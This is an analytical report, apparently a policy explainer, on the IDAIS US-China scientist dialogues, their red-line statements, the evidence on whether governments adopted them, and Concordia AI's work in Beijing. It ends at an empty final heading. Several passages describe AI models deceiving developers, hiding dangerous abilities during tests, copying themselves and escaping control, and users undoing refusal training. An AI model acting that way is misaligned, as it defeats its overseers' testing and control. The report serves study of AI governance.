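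Neither account explains who wrote the first draft or how the group settled disagreements. Whoever writes the first draft in a negotiation has a lot of influence over the result. The recommendations alone run to more than 600 words of fairly technical English, which about 30 people would struggle to write from scratch in a day or so. The Forum's staff probably arrived with a draft or did a good deal of editing afterwards. They had time to edit, since the statement came out on 16 September, eight days after the meeting ended.

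On the second day, policymakers and other experts joined, including Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland. The scientists presented the statement to them, and the whole group discussed how governments might carry it out. Meeting without officials first may have kept the scientists from softening their proposals to suit them. But it also meant that the scientists had already agreed on most of the statement before anyone with experience of government could object that a proposal was unworkable.

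The last step was to sign and publish the statement. A signature doesn't prove that someone took part in all of the drafting. Robinson signed although she joined only on the second day, and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, took part remotely. Forum staff sign too, including four who signed the Venice statement, so the Forum advocates for the proposals as well as organizing the talks. A mediator who wanted both sides to see him as neutral would normally not sign.

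The meetings in China followed much the same order but ended with a different audience. According to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the scientists in Beijing drew up their statement on the first day and on the second met senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. FAR.AI reported that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement, though expressing enthusiasm in a private meeting with famous scientists doesn't commit an official to anything. In Shanghai, the group also went on to meet senior officials and technology executives.

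IDAIS is still a Track II dialogue, since the Chinese officials came only to hear the results. But it isn't entirely separate from government. The signatories in Venice included a serving official from Singapore, an assistant chief executive of the country's media and technology regulator.

### Why the host city alternates, and what a local partner adds

The meetings have alternated between Europe and China, never taking place in the United States. The reasons are probably practical. Meeting in China gives foreign scientists access to people who would be unlikely to fly to Oxford for a weekend. The Chinese signatories at Ditchley were academics and the chairman of a research institute. In Beijing they also included the chief executive of Zhipu AI, one of China's leading model developers, and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. In Shanghai a co-founder of the developer StepFun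 signed.

Europe is a convenient place to meet because Chinese researchers can have trouble getting American visas and some Americans are reluctant to travel to China. Meeting there also lets the organizers bring in other governments and institutions. For example, the Venice signatories included the chair of the European committee that writes technical standards for AI.

The Forum and FAR.AI have described two sessions at which the scientists briefed senior Chinese officials, but no comparable session with serving American officials. A hawk could fairly ask why a dialogue between two sides includes briefings for only one government, though American officials may have heard about the results in private.

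A local partner can provide the venue, as the Berggruen Institute did in Venice. It also brings its own people, such as the founding chairman, current chairman and director of the Beijing Academy of AI, who all signed the Beijing statement. A partner matters even more in China, because the law generally requires a foreign non-profit with no registered office there to work through a Chinese organization. A respected institute can also reach officials and company heads who don't know the Forum.

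Most of the partners already had ties to the series. Russell founded CHAI, which helped organize the first meeting. HongJiang Zhang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, had signed the Ditchley statement before his institute co-hosted the second meeting. Yao is dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, signed three statements before the initiative co-hosted the London meeting. Siddiqui of the Forum is an affiliate of the initiative, according to SCAI's *Saad Siddiqui* (2025). These ties make meetings easier to arrange because the partners already trust the organizers. They also mean that hosts rarely come from outside the circle that already shares the scientists' view of the risks.

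Partners can also help with publicity, though they are not neutral observers. In an article in Noema, Gardels called the Venice meeting the "most substantive consensus so far" and praised the authority of "disinterested scientists". He is the magazine's editor-in-chief and a co-founder of the Berggruen Institute, which had just hosted the meeting.

### What else the Forum does

The Safe AI Forum also conducts research on AI governance, advises other non-profits with similar aims and runs workshops. Some of its research is about dialogues themselves, including the 2025 paper on promising topics for US–China talks, whose first author is Siddiqui. A convener has an interest in finding many promising topics, but such research can also help it avoid topics on which neither side could change its position.

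The staff also take part in other organizations' work. Heide and Siddiqui both contributed to the Singapore conference in April 2025. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) names Siddiqui in a long list that includes people from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute. Two people from that academy had signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai a year earlier, and one of them, Hu Naying, is also on the Singapore list. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists Heide under policy and governance.

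## What do the scientists' joint statements say, and have governments acted on them?

IDAIS participants have issued a joint statement after each of their five meetings. The scientists ask governments to make developers show that powerful AI systems are safe, and to agree on things that no system should do. China, the European Union and California have since adopted policies that resemble parts of the statements. But nobody has shown that any of these governments acted because of a statement, and none is known to have taken up the most expensive requests.

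### The five statements compared

The Shanghai entries in the table rely on IDAIS's own summary and on quotations in Concordia AI's account of the meeting.

| Statement | Danger | Main demands | Addressed to | Enforcement | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, October 2023 | Misuse, loss of control, "existential risk" | Registration of powerful models, outside audits, a third of AI research budgets for safety | Governments and developers | Immediate shutdown of systems that cross a red line | What the red lines are |
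| Beijing, March 2024 | AI that copies itself, seeks power, deceives, launches cyberattacks or helps design weapons | Five red lines, with the burden of proof on developers | Governments, developers, scientists | Market access that depends on an international audit | How to measure a violation |
| Venice, September 2024 | Catastrophe from loss of control or malicious use | Emergency agreements, proof of safety, research on verification | Mainly governments | Audits, expert approval, possible loss of market access | Which international body would be in charge |
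| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI that deceives its developers and escapes control | Testing and monitoring, verifiable red lines, research on safer designs | Developers and governments | An international body for standards and verification | Any penalty, in the organizers' summary |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological attacks by non-state groups | Testing before release, delays, access controls, screening of DNA orders | Governments, especially the US and China, and developers | A "legal compact" | Attacks by governments |

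The statements became more specific over time. At Ditchley, the scientists warned of an existential risk "in the coming decades". In London, they made a forecast for the next 12 months and recommended particular safeguards for particular kinds of model.

The statements did not become more demanding, however. The Ditchley statement, which CHAI published in English and Chinese, already contained some of the toughest requests. The signatories wanted governments to register every model above a certain level of ability, including open-source copies and modified versions, and to monitor large data centres. They also wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in the same proportion. The Beijing statement kept the one-third figure. The Venice statement instead proposed research funds worth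 "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research, and the London statement gave no figure.

The change in Venice may have come late. Gardels printed a version of the recommendations in which the funding target was still a third and developers had to show that their design has a low probability of harm. The version in a public database of AI policy documents, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), calls for a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. It seems likely that Gardels had an earlier draft, in which case the signatories relaxed the funding target but required stronger evidence of safety.

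### Beijing's red lines

At Ditchley, the scientists proposed that operators shut down any AI system that crossed a red line, along with all its copies, but they didn't say what the lines were. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they listed five:

- No system should be able to make copies of itself, or make itself better, unless a human explicitly approves and helps. Building a new system that is at least as capable also counts.
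- No system should take actions to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

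The rule on deception matters because tests for the other four depend on it. If a model could explain how to make a nerve agent but hid that ability whenever it detected a test, it would pass the weapons test, and its developer would release it.

Regulators can use the list to see what to worry about, but not to decide when to act. The scientists gave no figure for "serious" losses and no test of when an increase in power is undue. The rule on self-improvement is also hard to apply. AI already writes much of the code that developers use to build new models, and it is unclear whether an engineer who approves each batch without reading it closely has given "explicit human approval and assistance". The signatories knew about this problem and called for methods to make the lines testable before any system came close to crossing one.

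They also wanted developers to bear the burden of proof, and suggested meeting it with "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". Companies already run empirical evaluations, but nobody can prove mathematically that a large language model will never help a terrorist, so a developer who could choose among these standards would choose the evaluations.

The proposed enforcement is bolder. Each country would write rules that met a global standard, an international audit would check them, and access to global markets would depend on the result. Aviation has something similar, in that the United States restricts airlines from countries whose aviation regulators fail an American audit. But under the Beijing proposal, outsiders would also audit the American and Chinese governments, and a failed audit could shut American or Chinese companies out of foreign markets.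 Neither government has shown any sign of accepting that.

### Venice: emergencies, safety cases and verification

In Venice, the scientists then addressed the institutions that would enforce the red lines. Futurism, a technology news site, called the resulting statement "relatively vague" on the risks themselves. This criticism is only partly fair, since the signatories referred readers to the Beijing list.

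Their first proposal was a set of emergency preparedness agreements. Each country would have an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents, and an international body would bring these authorities together to agree on model registration, incident reporting, contingency plans and "tripwires", warning signs that trigger a response agreed in advance. For example, if a model in an American laboratory copied itself to an outside server, the developer would report it to the American authority, which would carry out its contingency plan and warn its Chinese counterpart to look for the same behaviour. It makes sense to agree on this beforehand because during an emergency each government might suspect the other of lying.

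The scientists also proposed a safety assurance framework with stricter rules for more capable models. A model below the early-warning threshold would need only limited testing. For a model above it, the developer would have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the system is safe, like those engineers produce for nuclear plants. Independent auditors would get access to the developer's staff, systems and records. Governments could also require outside experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it. Monitoring would continue after release, with automatic checks that could shut the model down if someone used it in conditions the safety case didn't cover.

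The effect of this proposal could depend on how strictly regulators apply it. The signatories wrote that the science needed to control advanced AI does not yet exist. If they are right, no developer could write a convincing safety case for a sufficiently powerful model. A strict regulator would then have to block every such model, while a lenient one could reduce the requirement to paperwork by accepting a large volume of test results.

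The scientists' last proposal was for research on ways to verify what developers and governments say about safety, including independent audits, software that records what a developer did, and mechanisms built into AI chips. If Beijing declared that no Chinese company was training a model above an agreed size, for example, chips that securely recorded their own use might let inspectors confirm this without seeing the models. Reliable methods would do much to answer hawks who say that nobody can check Chinese promises. But the scientists were asking for money to develop them, and wrote only that such methods "may" one day let states verify each other's claims.

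They also asked governments to treat safety research as an area of cooperation separate from the race to build more capable AI. The two are hard to separate because a technique that makes a model follow its developer's instructions more reliably makes it safer, but can also make it a better product or a more useful military tool. Research on testing for dangerous abilities is easier to share, although a detailed test for bioweapons knowledge can contain some of that knowledge.

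### Shanghai and London: dangers already present

According to Concordia, earlier IDAIS statements mostly placed the risks in the future, whereas the Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. The organizers say the statement includes several examples. Such evidence usually comes from experiments that put a model in an artificial situation, so it shows that the behaviour is possible but not how often it happens in ordinary use.

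The Shanghai demands mostly repeat earlier ones, including testing before and after release and red lines that other countries can verify. The main addition is research into systems that are "safe by design", with safety built in from the start. Developers now usually train a model and then try to correct its behaviour, but a deceptive model might only learn to hide the behaviour instead.

In London, the scientists predicted that AI would give non-state actors with minimal capacity "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within the next year", or by about April 2027, according to the text published by Tsinghua AIR. Their examples included attacks that once required a well-resourced organization, such as shutting down hospitals, water systems or air traffic control. They considered some damage already likely.

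The forecast is useful because it has a date, so everyone can check it next spring. But the word "certain" makes it easy to fulfill. If an amateur used AI to find and exploit one serious flaw in a web browser, the signatories could claim they were right, even if no hospital lost power. The statement also cites no studies. The scientists were more careful about the evidence on biology. They wrote that in two years AI had gone from well below to above the level of experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, planning experiments and solving laboratory problems. They claimed only that, as of mid-2025, it could help non-experts with "some steps" of laboratory work.

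The recommendations are the most practical in the series. Before releasing a model with strong hacking abilities, a developer would give trusted defenders access to it, so that a hospital software company, for example, could fix weaknesses in its products before attackers found them. Governments and developers would agree on levels of ability that trigger testing and a delayed release. Firms that make DNA to order would have to screen for dangerous sequences, and researchers would need vetting to use the riskiest biological tools.

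The scientists treated open-weight models separately, because a developer can't take one back after people have downloaded it. They recommended removing the most dangerous biological material from the training data so the model never learns it. They admitted that this would only slow the spread of the knowledge, but the other safeguard, training a model to refuse dangerous requests, is one that users can often undo. This recommendation would especially affect Chinese companies, since most of China's leading developers release open-weight models. Identity checks on customers would affect the leading American companies more, because they mostly keep their best models closed.

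### Wording that both governments can accept

The Ditchley, Beijing, Venice and London statements don't mention the subjects that divide the two governments most: American export controls on chips, autonomous weapons, AI in nuclear command, and state surveillance. Leaving them out probably made agreement possible, but it also means the statements don't help resolve some of the disputes most likely to block an official deal.

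Other passages let each side choose its own interpretation. In Beijing, the scientists called for measures to stop the spread of the most dangerous technologies "while ensuring broad access to the benefits". An American official could cite the first half to support chip controls, and a Chinese official could cite the second half to oppose them. The London signatories wanted a "legal compact", which could mean a treaty, a set of national laws or a contract between a government and a company.

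Translation adds more ambiguity. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a Chinese official can endorse "AI *anquan*" while thinking partly of political stability or protection from foreign interference. In the English version of the Ditchley statement, developers must show "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems won't cross red lines, while in the Chinese version they must do so to obtain regulators' approval. The Chinese wording sounds more like a licensing requirement, which is more familiar in China's AI regulation than in America's.

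The London statement has two larger differences. The English version puts "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives, presumably by mistake. The more important difference is in the definition of "non-state actors," which in English includes individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI, but in Chinese refers to actors without government authorization. A private firm that hacks foreign targets on contract for a security ministry could fall under the English definition but not the Chinese one. American prosecutors have charged employees of a Chinese company with this kind of work, so a hawk would want to know which definition applies. The difference was probably unintentional, and neither version covers hacking by the governments themselves.

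### The Singapore Consensus

A similar group of experts produced the Singapore Consensus at a government-hosted meeting about research. More than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed to the 2025 edition, according to the hosts' account, *Strengthening global AI Safety*. The conference aimed to identify technical research that experts broadly agree is valuable, as SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) explains. The final text covers research on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling them after release.

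The 2025 conference involved many of the same people, including three of the four IDAIS founders, Bengio, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, who helped plan it. Chinese contributors from Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory worked on the text with researchers from American companies such as OpenAI. The 2026 edition again listed Chinese contributors, including Hu Naying of the government-affiliated China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT).

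Governments can accept the Singapore texts more easily because doing so requires less of them. A government can agree that researchers should study how to detect deception without promising to ban deceptive models. IDAIS participants, by contrast, want governments to register models, delay releases and possibly restrict trade. The two projects' research goals overlap a good deal, and a scientist could use the Singapore list to plan the work that the Venice signatories wanted governments to fund. Together, the 2025 and 2026 editions show only that experts from both countries can agree on what to study, and they don't commit either government to paying for it.

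### Has China acted on the statements?

Ya-Qin Zhang has made the strongest claim of influence. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, he said the IDAIS statements had become "a critical and credible source of references for many governments", including China's, as they wrote policies and regulations. Zhang is well connected and may know this from the officials involved, but he co-founded IDAIS and named no policy, official or government department. Officials can also use a document as a reference without changing anything because of it.

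No known Chinese policy includes spending a third of research budgets on safety or tying market access to an international audit. The scientists' statements request both, and these requests are unusual enough that finding them in a policy would suggest copying. The similarities between Chinese policy and the statements are in more general ideas, which officials could have found in many places.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, guidance from China's national committee on cybersecurity standards, is the best candidate for government action on the statements. It appeared in September 2024, six months after the Beijing meeting. The framework warns that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. Copying and power-seeking are both on the Beijing list, which the scientists had presented to senior Chinese officials, so the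 timing is consistent with the list having influenced the framework.

However, Chinese officials were discussing loss of control before IDAIS existed. In July 2023, three months before the Ditchley meeting, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the speech. In November 2023, China also signed the Bletchley Declaration, an agreement among governments that mentioned problems of control. The Beijing meeting may have made Chinese experts more specific about copying and power-seeking, but the Chinese government already knew of the general concern.

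The second version of TC260's framework, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. MIRI, an American non-profit that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, also quotes a TC260 text on recursive self-improvement, disobedience and deception. Deception was the theme of the Shanghai meeting, but a Chinese standards expert could instead have learned about it from AI companies, which have published a good deal of evidence about deceptive models.

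The China AI Safety and Development Association may be another result. This coalition of Chinese institutions began at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Five months earlier, the Venice signatories had urged governments to fund such institutes properly. At the July 2025 World AI Conference, an official from a centre under China's main economic planning agency said that several institutions had founded the association "with the support of the government". According to Concordia, no official had publicly confirmed this before.

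Yao and Xue Lan, who had signed IDAIS statements, spoke at the association's session there. CAICT, a member of the association, employs two people who had signed the Shanghai statement that week. So people in the association probably knew the IDAIS proposals well. But China had another good reason to create it. Britain and the United States had set up safety institutes in 2023, and several countries formed a network of them in 2024 without China. Beijing needed an organization to represent it alongside these institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest, who studied the association for the Carnegie Endowment in June 2025, expected it to matter for discussions of frontier risks but to face substantial obstacles at home. Guest had co-written the 2023 handbook with Heide.

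At the same session, representatives of CAICT, Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another institute released voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies, the Chinese security news site Secrss (2025) reported. The new version added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks to the December 2024 version, and the number of participating companies rose from 17 to 22. The companies promised to have safety teams and test their models, but the text doesn't define frontier risks, and the companies' published examples of their safety work are fairly generic. The IDAIS scientists had asked for independent audits and proof of safety, which are much harder to fake.

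The conference also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which calls for emergency response, sharing information about threats, and mutual recognition of safety tests between countries. The Venice signatories had also wanted countries to recognize each other's safety frameworks. The plan came out the day after the Shanghai meeting ended, so that meeting can't have shaped it. Earlier meetings might have, but the conference issued the plan in its own name, not the central government's, and the plan does not say who should carry it out.

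The Shanghai AI Laboratory provides a more direct link. Two of its researchers signed the Venice statement, which proposed early-warning thresholds below each red line. Less than a year later, the laboratory and Concordia published a framework for managing frontier risks that included red lines and early-warning indicators. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication, and the laboratory then tested 18 models against it. However, the laboratory's director had already proposed yellow and red lines in July 2024, after the Beijing meeting but before the Venice one, and Western companies were using similar thresholds. IDAIS therefore probably contributed to this work, but as one source among several. The laboratory is state-backed but is not a regulator.

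Famous scientists have access to Chinese leaders. On 24 July 2025, during the Shanghai dialogue, Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary and one of the 24 members of the Politburo. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) begins its account of Chen's remarks with AI as a strategic priority for the city's development. The official accounts of this meeting and another with a vice minister of science don't reveal which risks Hinton raised.

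In July 2026, the *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) warned that advances in frontier AI could threaten critical infrastructure. The IDAIS scientists had given the same warning in London in April, and Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* had publicized it in China. But the scientists may not have prompted the conference's warning, since by then any government that followed the news about AI and hacking had reason to worry about its power grid and banks.

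### Has the West?

Some Western policies came too early for IDAIS to have caused them. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to report very large training runs. The Ditchley signatories publicly called for registration the next day, but American officials had spent months preparing the order. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, moving American policy on this point away from what the scientists want.

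Bengio is the link between the statements and European policy. He signed the Beijing statement and helped lead the drafting of the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code asks developers of the most powerful models to assess risks that include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, all of which appear in the Beijing statement. But Bengio had written and spoken about these dangers independently of IDAIS, and would very likely have brought the same views to Brussels without the Beijing meeting.

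California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to report serious safety incidents, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Incident reporting was one of the Venice requests, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, signed the Venice statement before co-leading the expert group whose 2025 report shaped the law. But California legislators had already passed a bill with similar requirements in August 2024, about a week before the scientists met in Venice. The governor vetoed that bill.

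In one documented use of a statement, Concordia AI mentioned the recent Beijing dialogue at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 as a source of ideas for international red lines. At the same summit, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. Zhipu AI, whose chief executive had signed the Beijing statement two months earlier, was the only one from mainland China. The Beijing meeting may have made Zhipu more willing to join, but it is unlikely to explain the pledge itself, since Anthropic had published a policy based on such thresholds in 2023.

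The idea of red lines has also spread to a public campaign, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which Russell's centre at Berkeley helped organize. In September 2025, the *Call* urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. As of early October 2026, governments had announced no such agreement.

In 2026, Bessent promised a direct US–China channel for reporting serious AI incidents, which is the closest official counterpart to the Venice proposals. It would cover only a small part of what the scientists wanted, leaving out registration, audits and safety cases. His department probably did not need the Venice proposals to think of it, since hotlines between rivals date back to the Cold War. Bessent also defended the channel alongside chip controls and an American lead in AI, whereas the scientists had asked governments to keep safety separate from that competition.

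## What does Concordia AI do in Beijing, and how independent can it be?

Concordia AI, a small group in Beijing, is the source of much of what English-speaking readers know about Chinese AI safety policy, including some of the evidence on whether Beijing acted on the scientists' statements. It explains Chinese policy to foreigners, advises Chinese institutions and companies, and brings experts from both sides together. It criticizes Chinese policy and companies more than a hawk might expect, but it depends on the goodwill of the authorities it writes about.

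### From consultancy to "social enterprise"

Brian Tse, Concordia's founder and chief executive, is a former J.P. Morgan investment banker, according to Singapore Conference on AI's *Brian Tse* (2025). He told The Cognitive Revolution that he advised OpenAI around 2019 on releasing early language models such as GPT-2. He then returned to Beijing and worked with the Beijing Academy of AI, later an IDAIS partner, on one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution. He founded Concordia around that time.

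*New report on the state of AI safety in China* shows that the group still used the name Concordia Consulting when it published its first big report in October 2023. Tse now calls it an "independent social enterprise". A social enterprise is a business with a social aim, but Chinese national law has no separate category for one, so the label indicates little about who owns or controls the group.

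Concordia has offices in Beijing and Singapore. Kwan Yee Ng, a senior program manager, handles its Track II dialogues and dealings with the United Nations, according to Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*. Ng previously worked at Peking University with Wang Jisi, a leading Chinese scholar of relations with the United States. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence chaired by Bengio, lists Ng among its contributors. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, from spring 2026, announced that seven more people were joining the group to work on research, events and safety testing.

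### The reports and the newsletter

Concordia's best-known publication is its report *The State of AI Safety in China*. The first edition was about 160 pages long, and Tse handed it to other guests at the Bletchley summit. Staff then briefed more than a dozen organizations on it, including Brookings and Google DeepMind, according to the 2024 edition. The latest edition came out in July 2026.

A central part of the report is a count of technical papers on frontier AI safety with substantial Chinese authorship. Concordia found that nearly 15 a month came out in the six months before May 2024, up from six a month in the seven months before that. It also identified 11 key research groups, including a group only if one of its researchers was among the last two or three authors, usually the senior ones, on at least three such papers. By late 2025, Concordia's database of these papers held more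 than 700.

These numbers are good evidence that Chinese researchers are increasingly interested in the subject. They are weaker evidence about priorities, because all AI research was growing too. They also don't show whether Chinese companies use any of the results.

Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, came out about every two weeks in autumn 2026. It covers new rules, international talks, expert opinion and technical papers. Most policy items separate what happened from what Concordia thinks it implies, so a reader can accept the account of events but disagree with the interpretation.

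### Forums, workshops and summits

Concordia AI has held its forum at the World AI Conference since at least July 2024, when it listed Ya-Qin Zhang and Bengio among the guests. In 2026 the speakers also included Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, and Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

Concordia AI's closed workshops are smaller and more technical. On 3 December 2024, it and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, which promotes AI testing, hosted more than 20 people from over six countries under the Chatham House Rule. According to Concordia AI's published summary, the group thought formal testing standards might be premature and favoured building open sets of tests together. They did not agree on a way to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of models without hampering useful research, though one suggestion was to limit access to vetted users. They also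 warned that companies would hide accidents if regulators punished those that reported them too harshly.

Six months after Tse attended the Bletchley summit, Concordia was one of ten academic and civil society groups invited to the Seoul summit, where Tse spoke in the ministers' session. According to Concordia's transcript, he drew on the IDAIS red lines and called for an international network to test models for early warnings, and for responses prepared in advance. He told the ministers, many of whom probably did not know, that a government-affiliated think tank and two government-funded laboratories in China were already testing models for threats such as cyberattacks.

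### Advising companies and testing their models

Tse says Concordia helps leading AI companies write safety frameworks and put them into practice. Its most visible work of this kind is the risk framework it wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is not a company. Concordia's job advertisement *Researcher, AI x Biosecurity* lists consulting among the duties.

Concordia also tests companies' models for risks involving cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and loss of control. Its monitoring platform covers 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, according to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. This is valuable because companies' reports on their own models don't follow a common standard. But Concordia has a reason to be lenient with any developer it also advises, so readers of the results need to know which developers those are.

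### What foreign conveners get from it

Concordia's most visible service is interpreting Chinese views for outsiders. When Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to set up an AI dialogue between their governments, Concordia took about a week to publish *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a collection of Chinese expert reactions. In it, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS recommends sticking to narrow topics where the risks are clearly shared, such as communicating about AI incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warns that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. An American planning a dialogue could use the collection to choose an agenda and a guest list.

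Concordia noted that these were not official views. But it described another of its sources, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, only as "one of China's oldest and most respected foreign policy think tanks". Before sending an invitation, a convener would also want to know that Western analysts have long linked the institute to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service.

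Introductions are harder to trace because they happen in private, but Concordia's staff are well placed to make them. Tse, for example, sat on the steering committee of the 2026 Singapore Consensus with all four founders of IDAIS, according to Singapore AISI.

Concordia also convenes Track II talks itself. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, it co-hosted a workshop on preparing for crises caused by advanced AI. The other hosts were two Tsinghua institutes, the Carnegie Endowment and two Oxford groups.

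### Tse's argument in Time

In a 2025 op-ed in Time magazine, Tse argues against a view he thinks is common in Washington, that the United States can't risk caring about AI safety because China doesn't. He says Chinese leaders see safety as a condition for moving fast, and he quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang as saying that nobody can accelerate with confidence if the brakes are not under control.

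Tse draws some of his evidence from China's top leadership. In April 2025, Xi chaired a Politburo study session on AI and warned of "unprecedented" risks, and the national emergency plan now lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that local officials, investors and companies learn what the leadership wants from study sessions, but conceded that they may interpret the message differently. Xi also spoke of unprecedented opportunities, and an official with growth targets may pay more attention to those.

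The regulatory evidence is more concrete, but a sceptic would say that much of it is about censorship. Regulators require a safety assessment before a generative AI product goes on sale, and Tse wrote that they had recently removed more than 3,500 non-compliant products. The assessments deal heavily with forbidden political content, and the removals were part of a campaign whose targets included unregistered services and face-swapping tools. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) calls the political and ideological controls on generative AI extensive. A chatbot could satisfy all of these controls and still help someone design a virus. Tse's best answer is the emergency plan, which he says shows that Beijing treats AI as more than a content-control problem.

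He also points out that China issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years combined, and that the volume of frontier safety papers more than doubled in a year. The record of Chinese companies is less impressive. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave DeepSeek a failing grade, though it also failed the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* covered an evaluation that found GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), only a few months behind leading American models in ability but far behind in safety. Zhipu's chief executive had signed the IDAIS red lines two years earlier.

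Some evidence about Chinese institutions also supports the sceptics. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the China AI Safety and Development Association as "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system". In late 2025, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* covered a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of advanced AI, but gave it medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term. Official attention has increased since then. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had raised loss of control and the biological risks of AI.

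Tse's article is therefore convincing on its main point, that China is not ignoring AI safety, but it doesn't show that Beijing would make or keep an agreement with Washington. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire predicted that Beijing would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and recommended narrow talks combined with maximum pressure on export controls. He and Tse could both be right, since Beijing could fear AI accidents at home and still use talks with Washington to seek relief from chip controls.

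### What a group in Beijing can publish

Concordia AI regularly points out gaps in Chinese policy. In February 2026, CAICT, the research academy under the industry ministry, added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark. Concordia welcomed the change but noted that the academy's published results had narrowed during 2025 to hallucinations and the security of coding models. It also said nobody knew when the academy would publish results for the full range of new risks.

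Its coverage of new rules for AI companions was gentler. The draft rules required a human to take over in high-risk situations, such as when a user was considering suicide. The final version required only "necessary intervention measures" and a call to a guardian or emergency contact. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports this change plainly. Concordia commented that the government had removed requirements the industry would have found difficult to meet at scale, a milder response than a suicide-prevention campaigner would have given.

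Concordia can also publish bad news about AI models. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk scores had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. It has published tests of whether DeepSeek's models refuse dangerous biological requests, although DeepSeek is a source of national pride.

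In these examples Concordia says that a test is missing, a rule has become softer or a model is unsafe, but not that the leadership has the wrong policy or bad motives. In the issue on AI companions, it summarized a draft law by Nanjing University scholars that would ban "large-scale unlawful surveillance" and restrict the state's use of AI, but it did not mention the Chinese state's existing surveillance. Its 2024 report left out autonomous weapons to focus on non-military risks.

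Outsiders can't tell whether Concordia avoids surveillance and weapons by choice or out of caution. It writes about frontier AI safety, and a Western group with the same focus might leave out those subjects too. But writing about them could also get a Beijing organization into serious trouble.

Concordia also has a reason not to embarrass the people who could take away its positions in Chinese institutions. In spring 2026 it joined the new AI safety working group of TC260, the national standards committee. Zhou Bowen, whose laboratory wrote the risk framework with Concordia, chairs the group. One of the vice-chairs comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. According to GovAI's *Brian Tse*, Tse also advises the World AI Conference, sits on the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance, and is an expert for the think tank of the China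 Association for Science and Technology, the official body for scientists. These positions give Concordia a say in Chinese standards that few foreign safety groups could get.

Concordia has only limited independence. It appears to choose its own research topics, and it publishes findings that Chinese companies won't like. But it almost certainly couldn't campaign against the government's AI policy and keep working in Beijing. Its Singapore office might be able to publish bolder work, but the staff in Beijing could still suffer for it.

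### Why Western readers use it anyway

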